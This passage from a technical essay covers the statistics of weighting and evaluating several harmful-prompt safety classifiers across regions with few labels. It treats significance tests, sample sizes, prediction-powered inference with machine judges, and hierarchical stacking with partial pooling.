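Even if A had won all five, the p-value would have been 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This exact version of the test is somewhat cautious. For small tests, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.22 for the actual split here. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not estimate recall in this region.

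To estimate the size of the gap, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary win for each classifier before applying the textbook formula. The interval runs from A being 14 points behind B to A being 57 points ahead.

Knowing which classifier does better in a region isn't enough to justify regional weights, which help only if the classifiers compare differently there than elsewhere. Suppose B leads A by five points on the other 450 harmful prompts. A five-point lead for B is also well inside the interval for the language region, so these 12 prompts can't rule out that the classifiers compare the same way in that language as elsewhere.

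### How many labels a comparison needs

Let $d$ be the share of harmful prompts on which the classifiers disagree and $g$ the true gap in recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 level, the operator needs about

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

harmful prompts:

| Gap in recall | Disagreement | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 42% | 50 |
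| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 5 points | 20% | 630 |

The first row uses the rates measured in the language region. If those are the true rates, a sample of 12 harmful prompts has only about a 9% chance of giving an exact p-value below 0.05. For the difference to be significant, A's measured lead would have to be at least 50 points, twice its true lead. An operator who acts only on significant differences will therefore miss most real differences in small regions and overestimate the ones they detect.

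A five-point gap between two decent guards is probably more typical. With 10% disagreement and 12 harmful prompts, the better guard scores higher only half the time, ties 37% of the time and scores lower 12% of the time. Finding 310 harmful prompts would require labelling about 1,550 prompts in this language if a fifth are harmful, as in the sample, and about 4,400 if only 7% are.

False positive rates are estimated from more data, but low rates are hard to tell apart. Suppose A flags none of the 48 harmless prompts. A guard with a 6% false positive rate would have a 5% chance of doing the same, so A's rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. As a rule of thumb, if a guard flags none of $n$ harmless prompts, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

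### When 120 prompts are worth 16

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts from the same forum, annotator or template tend to be easy or hard for a classifier together, so each one adds less information. If prompts come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between results in the same group is $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

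Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the spread of a model's scores, using a set of maths problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, compared with about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project.

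If an operator short of labels rewrites each of the 12 harmful prompts in ten ways, and the correlation is as high as for the maths templates, the resulting 120 prompts provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

If all the prompts in a region come from one source, the operator can't tell from them how different another source would be. Resampling whole sources is a standard way to account for grouping, but when Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single project, the intervals from this method never contained the score on the full benchmark. When ordinary intervals were instead widened using a correlation estimated from earlier results, about 95% of them contained that score. The operator could similarly estimate $\rho$ from larger regions, if it seems likely to be similar in the small one.

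### How flexible weights fit noise

In the four-prompt example, the best fixed weights gave a mean log score of −0.432. If the weights can differ for every prompt, the best choice on the labelled data is to put all the weight for each prompt on the classifier that gave its true label the higher probability. This raises the mean log score to −0.198 but doesn't help with new prompts, because making the same choice for a new prompt would require its label. Yao and colleagues point out that any sufficiently flexible weighting does this, and call it "purely over-fitting".

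Suppose that on each prompt a coin toss decides which of two classifiers gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and which gives it 0.6. Fully flexible weights score −0.105 on the labelled prompts, an apparent gain of 0.18 over the −0.288 from equal weights. On new prompts, the weights fall on the better classifier half the time and the average score is −0.308, which is 0.02 worse than with equal weights.

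Separate weights for each region are less flexible than that, but small regions have much the same problem. Yao and colleagues combined five models that predicted whether households in Bangladesh would switch to a neighbour's well to avoid arsenic. Only 7% of respondents had a high school education or more, which would be about 140 of the 2,000 households used for fitting. When the researchers fitted the weights without sharing information between groups, the weights for that group depended largely on chance, and nearly all the fitted weights were close to 0 or 1. This method also gave the worst-calibrated combined predictions of the four compared.

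In the same paper's election forecasts, separate weights for each US state worked well in Florida and North Carolina shortly before the election, when there were many polls, but were unstable in states with few polls. Regional weights can likewise work in everyday chat, which has 240 harmful prompts, and fail in the language region, which has fewer.

### Picking winners and drawing regions

Picking the best classifier in each region makes the combination look better than it is. Suppose there are 20 regions with 12 harmful prompts each, and five classifiers that make independent errors and have a true recall of 75% in every region. In a typical region, the best of the five will appear to catch about 89% of harmful prompts. If the operator instead picks one classifier using all 240 prompts, it will appear to catch about 78%. Regional selection seems to add 11 points of recall, but both methods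 catch 75% of new harmful prompts. Real classifiers make some of the same errors, which reduces this false gain but doesn't eliminate it.

Testing each region for significance doesn't solve the problem if there are many regions. If the classifiers are equally good everywhere, 20 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. A simple correction requires a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Two classifiers would meet that threshold only if they disagreed on at least ten of a region's 12 harmful prompts and the same classifier was right every time.

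Small groups also limit what studies of medical models can show. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a model that reads heart scans seemed to do better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients. The smaller groups had too few patients for the difference to be significant, even before any correction for multiple tests. The lack of significance doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about simulated survey respondents, similarly argues that a group with 30 human respondents is too small to support a strong claim of validity or invalidity.

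Drawing regions after seeing the errors is worse still. Suppose A and B are equally good and disagree on 60 harmful prompts, with each right on 30. If the operator draws a region around the 30 that A got right, A's recall there is 100% and B's is 0%, with a meaningless p-value of about two in a billion. No sensible clustering method would draw a region that extreme, but any method that searches for large gaps is biased toward regions like it.

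Such searches can still find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses them on medical models and checks the search methods by adding artificial marks to images, so that the true weak groups are known. More simply, an operator can search for regions using one half of the labels and measure the classifiers there using the other half.

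### Small and large neighbourhoods

Methods based on the nearest labelled prompts have to choose how many neighbours to use. With few neighbours, the estimate depends heavily on luck, which is called variance. With many, it includes prompts that differ from the new one, which is called bias. Suppose A's true recall is 60% for prompts just like the new one and rises by 0.1 points with each harmful neighbour further away. The error in the estimated recall, in percentage points, is then:

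| Harmful neighbours | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 300 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

Ten neighbours and 300 neighbours give equally poor estimates, because ten are too few to average out chance and 300 include prompts so far away that A's recall is different there. The best number in this case is about 80, but the operator can't calculate it because they don't know how fast A's recall changes with distance. More labels help because the same number of neighbours then fits into a smaller area.

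However, additional labels help slowly if prompts can differ in many ways. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, gives the standard rate for nearest-neighbour estimates. If the quantity being estimated changes gradually over a space with $D$ dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(D+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Halving the error takes 16 times as many labels in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in ten. An embedding of 384 numbers would require far too many labels if prompts varied in all 384 directions. They probably vary along far fewer, but even ten is a lot for 2,000 labels.

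### What no method can promise

Ideally, an operator would have a guarantee for each new prompt without assuming anything about how reliability changes from one prompt to the next. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain an unknown outcome a set share of the time, such as 95%. Existing methods can guarantee 95% on average over all cases without assumptions about the data. Earlier work had shown that no useful method can guarantee it separately for almost every possible input. If inputs vary continuously, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide on average, because a finite sample can never rule out an abrupt change at any particular input.

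Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee that holds for every subgroup making up at least 10% of cases. One crude way is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. These fail in 0.5% of cases overall, so even if all the failures fell in one subgroup of 10%, they would affect only 5% of it. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better. The guarantee is too demanding because it must hold for every conceivable subgroup, even one made up of exactly the cases where the method fails.

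Yes-or-no outcomes are no easier. Suppose every prompt has a 7% chance of being harmful. A method that has to work for every possible distribution can't assume that the chance is the same for all prompts. The bound in Barber's paper implies that the method's 95% intervals would be at least 64 percentage points wide on average, however many labels there are.

An operator who fixes the regions in advance can guarantee a minimum chance of catching the next harmful prompt. If the threshold in the language region is the lowest score among its 12 harmful prompts, the next harmful prompt from the same source has at least a 12/13, or 92%, chance of scoring at or above it. A 95% guarantee needs 19 harmful prompts. This method may cause many false alarms, because a single harmful prompt with a very low score makes the threshold equally low.

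Barber and colleagues also prove that useful guarantees are possible for simple families of regions, such as all balls (sets of points within some distance of a centre), if there are enough data. They measure a family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can separate in every possible way. Their result requires the VC dimension to be well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $\delta$ is the smallest share of cases a region can have and $n$ is the number of labels. With 2,000 labels and regions of at least 10% of cases, that limit is about 3.5. Balls in a 384-number embedding have a VC dimension of 385, so the result offers no assurance for a gate built on such embeddings.

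### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a more attainable goal. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, such as role-play and source code. The groups can overlap, so a role-play in the low-resource language counts towards both. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as

$$\max_{g}\ \sum_v \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x\in g,\ s(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

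where $g$ is a group, $v$ is a score and $y$ is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones.

For a small fixed collection of groups, the number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it is for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks, the worst case requires about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four. The first multicalibration algorithm had a much weaker guarantee, which works out to $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so halving the error takes 128 times as many labels.

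The definition weights each group by its size, so it can hide large errors in small groups. The language region has 3% of the labelled prompts, so it can add at most 0.03 to the error, even if its scores are completely wrong. An operator who cares about small regions should measure calibration inside each one, but that again means relying on only 60 labels.

Suppose a classifier scored every prompt with the share of harmful prompts in its region. It would be perfectly multicalibrated across the four regions on these labels, but its scores wouldn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same region. So multicalibration can make the combined score mean the same thing in every region, but the operator can't use it to decide which classifier deserves more weight.

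### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Human labels are expensive, but a language model can label thousands of prompts cheaply. Treating its labels as correct would carry its mistakes into the estimates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of human labels to measure the resulting bias and subtract it.

Suppose the operator wants to know how often A is wrong in the language region, counting both misses and false alarms. People have labelled 60 prompts, and a machine judge has labelled the same 60 and 6,000 others. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if A's verdict on prompt $i$ differs from the human label, and let $f_i$ be 1 if it differs from the judge's label. The estimate of A's error rate is

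$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{other prompts}} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}(Y_i-f_i),$$

with $N=6{,}000$ and $n=60$. For example, say that A is wrong on 21% of the 6,000 prompts according to the judge. On the 60 with human labels, A is wrong on 13 according to the judge but on 12 according to people. The judge overstates A's error rate there by one in 60, or 1.7 points, so the corrected estimate is 19.3%.

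The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}}.$$

If A's true error rate is 20%, the human labels alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/60}$, or 0.052. If the judge disagrees with people on 8% of prompts and its mistakes make A look worse as often as better, $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is 0.08. The standard error then falls to 0.037, about what 118 human labels would give without the judge.

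Precision depends on how often the judge disagrees with people, not on whether its mistakes lean one way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance for a yes-or-no judge. If all the mistakes in the example went in one direction, $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ would be 0.074, slightly less than before, because the correction removes a constant bias. If the mistakes were balanced and the judge disagreed with people on more than 16% of prompts, the estimate would be less precise than one from the human labels alone.

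A common safeguard is to multiply every $f_i$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of a poor judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best value is 0.75, which lowers the standard error to about 0.034. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, the level at which each human label is as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge. The squared correlation in the example is 0.56.

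Recall is harder to estimate this way than the overall error rate, because only 12 of the 60 human-labelled prompts are harmful. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to recall, false positive rates and AUC. They prove that, with the right tuning, using machine labels can't make the estimates less precise, but the proof holds only for large samples. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for any correction, and 12 harmful prompts seem too few to rely on here.

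### When the judge shares a blind spot

Suppose the judge makes the same mistake as A on half of the prompts that A gets wrong, and makes no other mistakes. If A's true error rate is 20%, the judge's labels give an estimate of 10%. With 6,000 machine labels and no correction, the standard error is only 0.004, so the operator would be very confident in an estimate that is half the true rate.

The judge's errors also distort comparisons between classifiers. If A and the judge both miss a type of harmful prompt that B catches, every catch counts as a false alarm by B. Weights fitted to the machine labels would then shift towards A for the prompts it misses. This could easily happen if A and the judge come from the same developer or learned from the same data.

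The human labels can correct this only if the operator picks the prompts to label at random. If people label only prompts that some classifier has flagged, no one will label the harmful prompts that every classifier misses, and the correction can't account for them. The labelled and unlabelled prompts also need to come from the same mix of traffic. Zou and colleagues have versions of the correction for when the mix differs, but these can't help with kinds of prompt that people never label.

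Random selection can also miss a rare blind spot. If A and the judge share a blind spot that covers 3% of prompts, there is a 16% chance that none of the 60 human-labelled prompts falls in it. If the judge agrees with the human labels on all 60, the formula gives the correction zero uncertainty, even though the judge could still be wrong on up to about 5% of prompts. The textbook interval had the same problem for a classifier that caught all 12 harmful prompts.

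The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, better agreement reduced false findings from uncorrected machine labels but didn't eliminate them.

Another approach estimates the missing labels from the classifiers' own scores. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones to estimate how likely each label is, given all the models' scores. In a test on hospital patients, its estimates of the models' quality had 5.3 times less error than estimates from labelled data alone for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times less for race and 2.4 times less for age. However, the method uses the same relationship between scores and labels for every group. If all the guards give low scores to harmful prompts in one language, it will estimate that most of those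 prompts are harmless. It is therefore risky for finding regional weaknesses, though it may work well where that relationship is the same in every region.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that averaging the judge's measured bias across many small regions gives biased estimates if the judge's mistakes differ between regions. They instead use labels from other regions to learn how the judge's scores relate to human labels, then correct the result with labels from the region itself. They prove that, for large samples, this beats the ordinary method with a well-chosen $\lambda$ only if the relationship is not a straight line. A straight line always fits a judge that answers only yes or no, because it gives only two scores, so an operator would need a judge with graded scores to get this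 advantage.

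## Sharing information between regions

The low-resource language has only 60 labelled prompts, but the operator has 1,940 more from the other three regions. If the classifiers' relative reliability is similar across regions, those prompts are evidence about this language too. Partial pooling uses them by pulling each region's weights towards a shared average, most strongly for regions with few labels. It works well if the regions are fairly alike, but it can make the weights worse for a region that has few labels and differs from the others.

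### One scale from fixed to separate weights

With two classifiers, the log-odds $\alpha_j=\log(w_A/w_B)$ describe the weights in region $j$. A value of 0 means equal weights, and 2.0 means a weight of 0.88 on A. Suppose the regions' true log-odds are scattered around a shared mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation, or spread, of $\sigma$. If the spread is zero, every region has the same weights, as in the fixed-weight stack. Statisticians call this complete pooling. If the spread is infinite, one region's weights give no information about another's, so the operator has to fit each region separately, which is called no pooling. Partial pooling covers everything in between.

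Say that the labels in the language region, taken alone, give an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5. The shared mean is 0.2 and the spread is 0.5. If all the errors are roughly normal, the best estimate weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{2.0/1.5^2+0.2/0.5^2}{1/1.5^2+1/0.5^2}=0.38.$$

This gives A a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.88. A region with standard error $s$ keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$ of its distance from the shared mean, which is 10% here. With 25 times as many labels, the standard error would be 0.3, the region would keep 74% of the distance, and A's weight would be 0.82.

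The spread matters as much as the number of labels:

| Spread between regions | Weight on A, standard error 1.5 | Weight on A, standard error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| No limit (separate weights) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A standard error of 1.5 is realistic for 60 prompts. Near a weight of $w$ on A, it is approximately

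$$s\approx\left[\sum_i\left(\frac{w(1-w)(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})}{w\,p_{A,i}+(1-w)\,p_{B,i}}\right)^2\right]^{-1/2},$$

where $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ are the probabilities that the classifiers gave to the true label. If one classifier gives 0.85 and the other 0.60 on every prompt, and the weights are about equal, 60 prompts give a standard error of 1.5. Prompts on which the two classifiers agree add nothing, so with similar guards it would be larger still.

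### Hierarchical stacking step by step

The formula above assumes that the operator knows the shared mean and the spread. Hierarchical stacking, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates them together with the weights. With $J$ regions and $K$ classifiers, it works as follows:

1. For each labelled prompt, record the probability $p_{k,i}$ that each classifier gave to the true label, as for fixed weights.
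2. Give each region $j$ and classifier $k$ a number $\alpha_{jk}$, and turn these into weights with a softmax, $w_{jk}=e^{\alpha_{jk}}/\sum_l e^{\alpha_{jl}}$. Set the last classifier's number to 0 in every region, because adding the same amount to all the numbers in a region would not change its weights.
3. Assume that each remaining classifier's numbers come from a normal distribution with that classifier's own mean and spread, $\alpha_{jk}\sim\text{normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k)$.
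4. Give the means and spreads priors of their own, called hyperpriors: $\mu_k\sim\text{normal}(\mu_0,\tau_\mu)$, and $\sigma_k\sim\text{normal}^+(0,\tau_\sigma)$, which is the positive half of a normal distribution.
5. Add the log scores of all the labelled prompts to the logs of these priors. Writing $j(i)$ for the region of prompt $i$, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{j(i)k}\,p_{k,i}\Bigr)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p(\alpha_{jk}\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p(\mu_k,\sigma_k).$$

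6. Draw several thousand samples from the posterior distribution whose log density is this total, up to a constant, and average the weights over the samples.

The first term has to be the sum of the log scores, not their mean. With the mean, 2,000 labels would carry no more total weight than one, and the priors would dominate the result.

For five classifiers and the running example's four regions, the model has 16 regional numbers, four means and four spreads. The combined score is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights over all the samples first gives exactly the same score as averaging the combined scores. The operator therefore needs the samples only for fitting, and in production needs only a table of 20 averaged weights, one for each classifier in each region.

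The prior depends somewhat on which classifier comes last. If the means are zero, the log-ratio between two of the other classifiers' weights has twice the prior variance of a log-ratio that involves the last classifier's weight. An operator can refit with a different classifier last to check that the choice makes little difference.

### Why the mode is no use

Fitting a model usually means finding the parameters with the highest posterior density, called the mode. Here, that would always produce fixed weights. If every region's number equals the shared mean, the normal density at that point is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so it grows without limit as the spread $\sigma$ shrinks. With two classifiers and four regions, cutting the spread from 0.5 to 0.001 raises the log density by $4\log 500$, or about 25. Forcing the regions to share weights lowers the log score by only a finite amount, so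 a small enough spread always outweighs the evidence for regional differences. Yao also shows that fixed-weight stacking is the mode of the hierarchical model when all the spreads are zero.

Sampling avoids this because it draws from each range of spreads in proportion to its total probability, which depends on volume as well as density. The density is very high near zero spread, but only in the tiny part of the parameter space where all four regional numbers are almost identical. A spread of 0.5 can therefore be well represented in the samples even though the density is higher near zero.

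A sampler can still get stuck in the narrow peak. The usual remedy is to write $\alpha_{jk}=\mu_k+\sigma_k z_{jk}$ and sample the $z_{jk}$, which have a standard normal prior whatever the value of $\sigma_k$.

### How well four regions reveal the spread

To estimate how much regions differ, we subtract the variance due to noise from the variance of their separate estimates. Suppose the estimates from four regions have a standard deviation of 1.0, and each has a standard error of 0.87. Noise accounts for 0.75 of the variance of 1.0, which leaves 0.25 and suggests a true spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 between regions. But a standard deviation calculated from four numbers is very imprecise. A 95% interval for the true spread runs from 0 to about 3.6, so the labels are compatible both with fixed weights and with almost no pooling. With 20 regions and the same standard errors, the interval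 would run from 0 to about 1.2.

With four regions, the estimates depend heavily on the hyperprior. A common choice for $\tau_\sigma$ is 0.5, which gives a spread below 1 a prior probability of about 95%. An operator should refit with values such as 0.25 and 1 to see what changes. If the language region's weight on A moves from 0.56 to 0.68, as in the table, the labels do not determine that weight precisely, and the operator should report the range as well as the middle figure.

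Splitting the same prompts into 20 regions would give the operator more estimates of how regions differ, but each would be noisier, so the split would not necessarily help. More regions help most when they come with additional labels.

### Prompts that belong to several groups

In the running example, a role-play in the low-resource language counts only as part of the language region. That throws away whatever the operator has learned about role-play. The additive version of the model avoids this by building each prompt's numbers from features, which can overlap:

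$$\alpha_k(x)=\mu_k+\sum_{m}\beta_{mk}f_m(x),\qquad \beta_{mk}\sim\text{normal}(0,\sigma_k).$$

If one feature marks role-play and another marks the language, a role-play in that language gets both adjustments. The formula assumes that the two add up. If A is good at role-play and at the language but bad at role-play in that language, the operator needs another feature for the combination, and would have very few labels to estimate its effect from.

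Features can also be continuous, such as prompt length. Yao and colleagues recommend splitting each continuous feature at its median into two features, one measuring how far a value lies below the median and the other how far it lies above. The weights can then change with length at different rates for short and long prompts. However, on each side of the median the log-odds keep changing at a constant rate, so the weights can become extreme far from the median, where there may be hardly any labels. For example, if two classifiers have equal weights at the median and one gains one unit of log-odds over the other for each unit above it, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 one unit above the median, but 0.98 and 0.02 four units above.

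### The same idea as a penalty

A ridge penalty is a simpler way to do partial pooling. The operator maximises the total log score minus $\lambda\sum_{j,k}(\alpha_{jk}-\mu_k)^2$. For a known spread, this is the same as using the normal prior, with $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$, so a spread of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 2. The operator chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation, because maximising over the penalty and the weights together would have the same problem as the mode.

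Unlike a ridge penalty, hierarchical stacking gives each classifier its own spread, so one guard's share can vary a lot between regions while another's stays almost constant. It also averages over the plausible spreads instead of using a single one. Both differences could help with 50 regions, but four regions contain too little information to estimate separate spreads well. A ridge penalty is also faster and much easier to debug, and I expect it to give similar weights in the running example if the operator chooses $\lambda$ sensibly.

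The feature-weighted stack described earlier treated everyday chat as the baseline and penalised the other regions' differences from it, so it pulled them all towards everyday chat. Hierarchical stacking pulls regions towards a mean to which every region contributes. Regions with more labels count more towards that mean, but less than in proportion to their labels. With a spread of 0.5, a region with a standard error of 0.3 counts about seven times as much as one with a standard error of 1.5. With no spread, it would count 25 times as much.

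### Wells in Bangladesh and polls in American states

The main evidence for hierarchical stacking comes from the well-switching data, which cover 3,020 households. The models use the arsenic level in a household's well, the distance to the nearest safe well, the education of the head of the household and membership of community associations to predict whether the household will switch to a neighbour's well. They differ mainly in how they use these measurements. For example, one uses the arsenic level and another uses its logarithm. The stacking weights can vary with all four features, and the four education levels act as regions.

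Yao and colleagues tried training sets of 100 to 1,200 households, with 50 random splits into training and test data. Hierarchical stacking consistently beat both fixed weights and the best single model. The group with at least a high school education made up 7% of households, so it would have had about seven members in the smallest training sets and 84 in the largest. Separate weights for that group depended largely on chance, and partial pooling makes the most difference for groups like this.

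A tutorial for NumPyro, a statistics library, repeats Yao and colleagues' example using six models, with 200 households for training and 1,500 for testing. It finds a small gain over fixed weights and warns that a single split proves nothing. The tutorial fits the weights for averaging the models' probabilities but then uses them to average log-odds, so the gain does not quite measure the method as described.

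The wells example is somewhat encouraging for an operator because it has only four education levels, as few as the regions in the running example. But its six models are variants of one regression, and none of them lets the effect of arsenic depend on education. Weights that vary with education do allow this, so some of the gain could come from fitting a better model of well-switching. A single regression with an interaction between arsenic and education might do as well. Safety classifiers come from different developers and training data, so their strengths could vary more between regions, or in ways that a few features don't capture.

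The second application uses polls for the 2016 US presidential election and has many more regions, because the weights vary by state. Hierarchical stacking again had a better log score than fixed weights or a single model. Separate weights worked well in states with many polls, and partial pooling barely changed them. In states with few polls, separate weights were unstable, and partial pooling kept the weights close to the national pattern. The operator in the running example has far fewer regions from which to estimate the spread of the weights.

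### BayesBlend and a catalogue of stars

*BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) describes a Python package that fits both fixed and hierarchical stacks. The package is a general tool for combining Bayesian models, though its real-world examples come from insurance. It also accepts predictions from non-Bayesian models, so an operator could use it with classifier scores. By default, it does not estimate the spread but gives each coefficient a standard normal prior, which acts much like a ridge penalty of fixed strength. To estimate the spread, an operator has to switch on partial pooling, which Haines and Goold recommend only with three or more coefficients.

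Their introductory example shows how a better score from varying weights can mislead. They simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes whose probability rises steadily from 0.01 to 1, and combined two models that each predict one constant probability, one low and one high. On the 33 outcomes kept for validation, the total log score was −20.38 with weights that changed over time and −23.07 with fixed weights. But neither model contains information about time. The weights themselves learned the rising trend, which a regression on time alone could also have learned. In the same way, a gate can classify text by choosing between two useless detectors.

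This could happen with regions too. If role-play has a higher share of harmful prompts than everyday chat, the fit may favour whichever guard gives higher scores in role-play, even if that guard is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Before treating regional weights as differences in reliability, the operator should give the fixed-weight stack a separate base rate for each region and check whether varying the weights still helps.

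In *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026) used hierarchical stacking to combine three models that estimate a star's mass or radius from its temperature, surface gravity, composition and luminosity. They kept 20% of their 488 well-measured stars for testing. For mass, the combination's mean log score was 0.034 higher than the best single model's, with a standard error of 0.024, so the improvement could easily be chance. For radius, they found no clear difference. They attribute this to the simpler relationship between radius and the measurements, which leaves the models with fewer complementary strengths.

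The published comparison covers the three single models, a set of empirical formulas and an older stack of six other models. It doesn't include a fixed-weight stack of the same three models, so it can't show whether varying the weights improved on fixed ones. The formula for the weights also has no constant term. A star at the median on every measurement therefore gets equal weights whatever the data, and the only fixed weights the formula can reproduce are equal ones. An operator who copies the formula should add a constant term.

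### A rare region that really is different

Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, meaning that before looking at the labels, the operator has no reason to expect one region to differ from the average more than another, or in a particular direction. When that is true, pooling tends to reduce error. With the numbers from the opening example, the pooled estimate for the language region has a smaller typical error than the region's own estimate as long as the true weight on A is between about 0.19 and 0.87. It also beats the shared mean unless the true weight is between about 0.46 and 0.63. In that range, the shared mean is already so close to the true weight that adding even 10% of the region's noise makes the estimate slightly worse.

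Suppose B is much better than A in the language, so that the right value is −2.0, which gives A a weight of 0.12. Even if the region's own estimate is exactly right, pooling changes it to −0.02, which gives A a weight of 0.50. A harmful request that gets 0.10 from A and 0.80 from B would score 0.72 with the right weights. With the pooled weights it scores 0.45 and is missed at a threshold of 0.5. Pooling shifts this estimate so far because the region has the fewest labels. If everyday chat differed from the average by the same amount, pooling would preserve most of the difference because the standard error there is about 0.3, and A's weight would be 0.20.

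The low-resource language is also the region where the operator has the best reason to doubt exchangeability, because guards vary widely in how much text they were trained on in such languages. The gaps described at the start, between Igbo and other languages for Llama Guard 3 and between two versions of Llama Guard on Chinese, concern particular guards and prompts, but they suggest that large differences between classifiers are more likely in a rare language than in a region such as role-play.

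A common defence against outliers is to replace the normal prior with a heavier-tailed one, such as a Student-t distribution. This shrinks a region's estimate less if it is both precise and far from the mean. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, the most probable value for everyday chat in the example above gives A a weight of 0.14, close to the right answer. For the language region, it gives 0.51. An estimate of −2.0 with a standard error of 1.5 looks like noise under either prior, so heavier tails mostly help regions that already have enough labels to be estimated well on their own.

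More direct is to let the mean depend on something the operator knows about the regions. If $z_j$ is 1 for low-resource languages and 0 otherwise, the prior becomes

$$\alpha_{jk}\sim\text{normal}(\mu_k+\gamma_k z_j,\ \sigma_k).$$

Estimates for low-resource languages are then pulled towards the average for that group. This requires several low-resource languages, because with only one, $\gamma_k$ can't be separated from that region's own deviation, and the prior on $\gamma_k$ would determine how much pooling takes place.

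The operator can test how well pooling works for regions with few labels by hiding most of the labels in a larger region. Role-play has 500 labelled prompts, 150 of them harmful. The operator keeps the labels on 40 of these, 12 of them harmful, refits the whole model, and compares fixed, separate and pooled weights on the other 460. Repeating this with other random samples of 40, and then with everyday chat and code, shows how much pooling helps or hurts when labels are scarce. The results may not hold for the language, which may differ from the average more than any region with enough labels to be tested this way.

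### Linking regions that resemble each other

Ordinary partial pooling treats every pair of regions as equally similar. A correlated prior links some regions more closely than others:

$$(\alpha_{1k},\dots,\alpha_{Jk})\sim\text{normal}\bigl((\mu_k,\dots,\mu_k),\ \sigma_k^2\,\Omega\bigr),$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of correlations between regions. If two regions have a correlation of 0.8, strong evidence that B is better in one of them shifts the estimate for the other as well.

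Suppose the operator adds a related language with plenty of labels, whose own estimate is also −2.0 but with a standard error of 0.3. With the same shared mean and spread as before and a correlation of 0.8, A's weight in the low-resource language falls from 0.50 to 0.24. The harmful request then scores 0.63, and the combination catches it. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the related language rather than the region's own 60 labels.

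The same correlated prior can also make the weights worse. If the related language's estimate is +2.0, the prior raises A's weight in the low-resource language to 0.75, when the right weight is 0.12. That is much worse than the 0.50 from ordinary pooling or the 0.55 from fixed weights.

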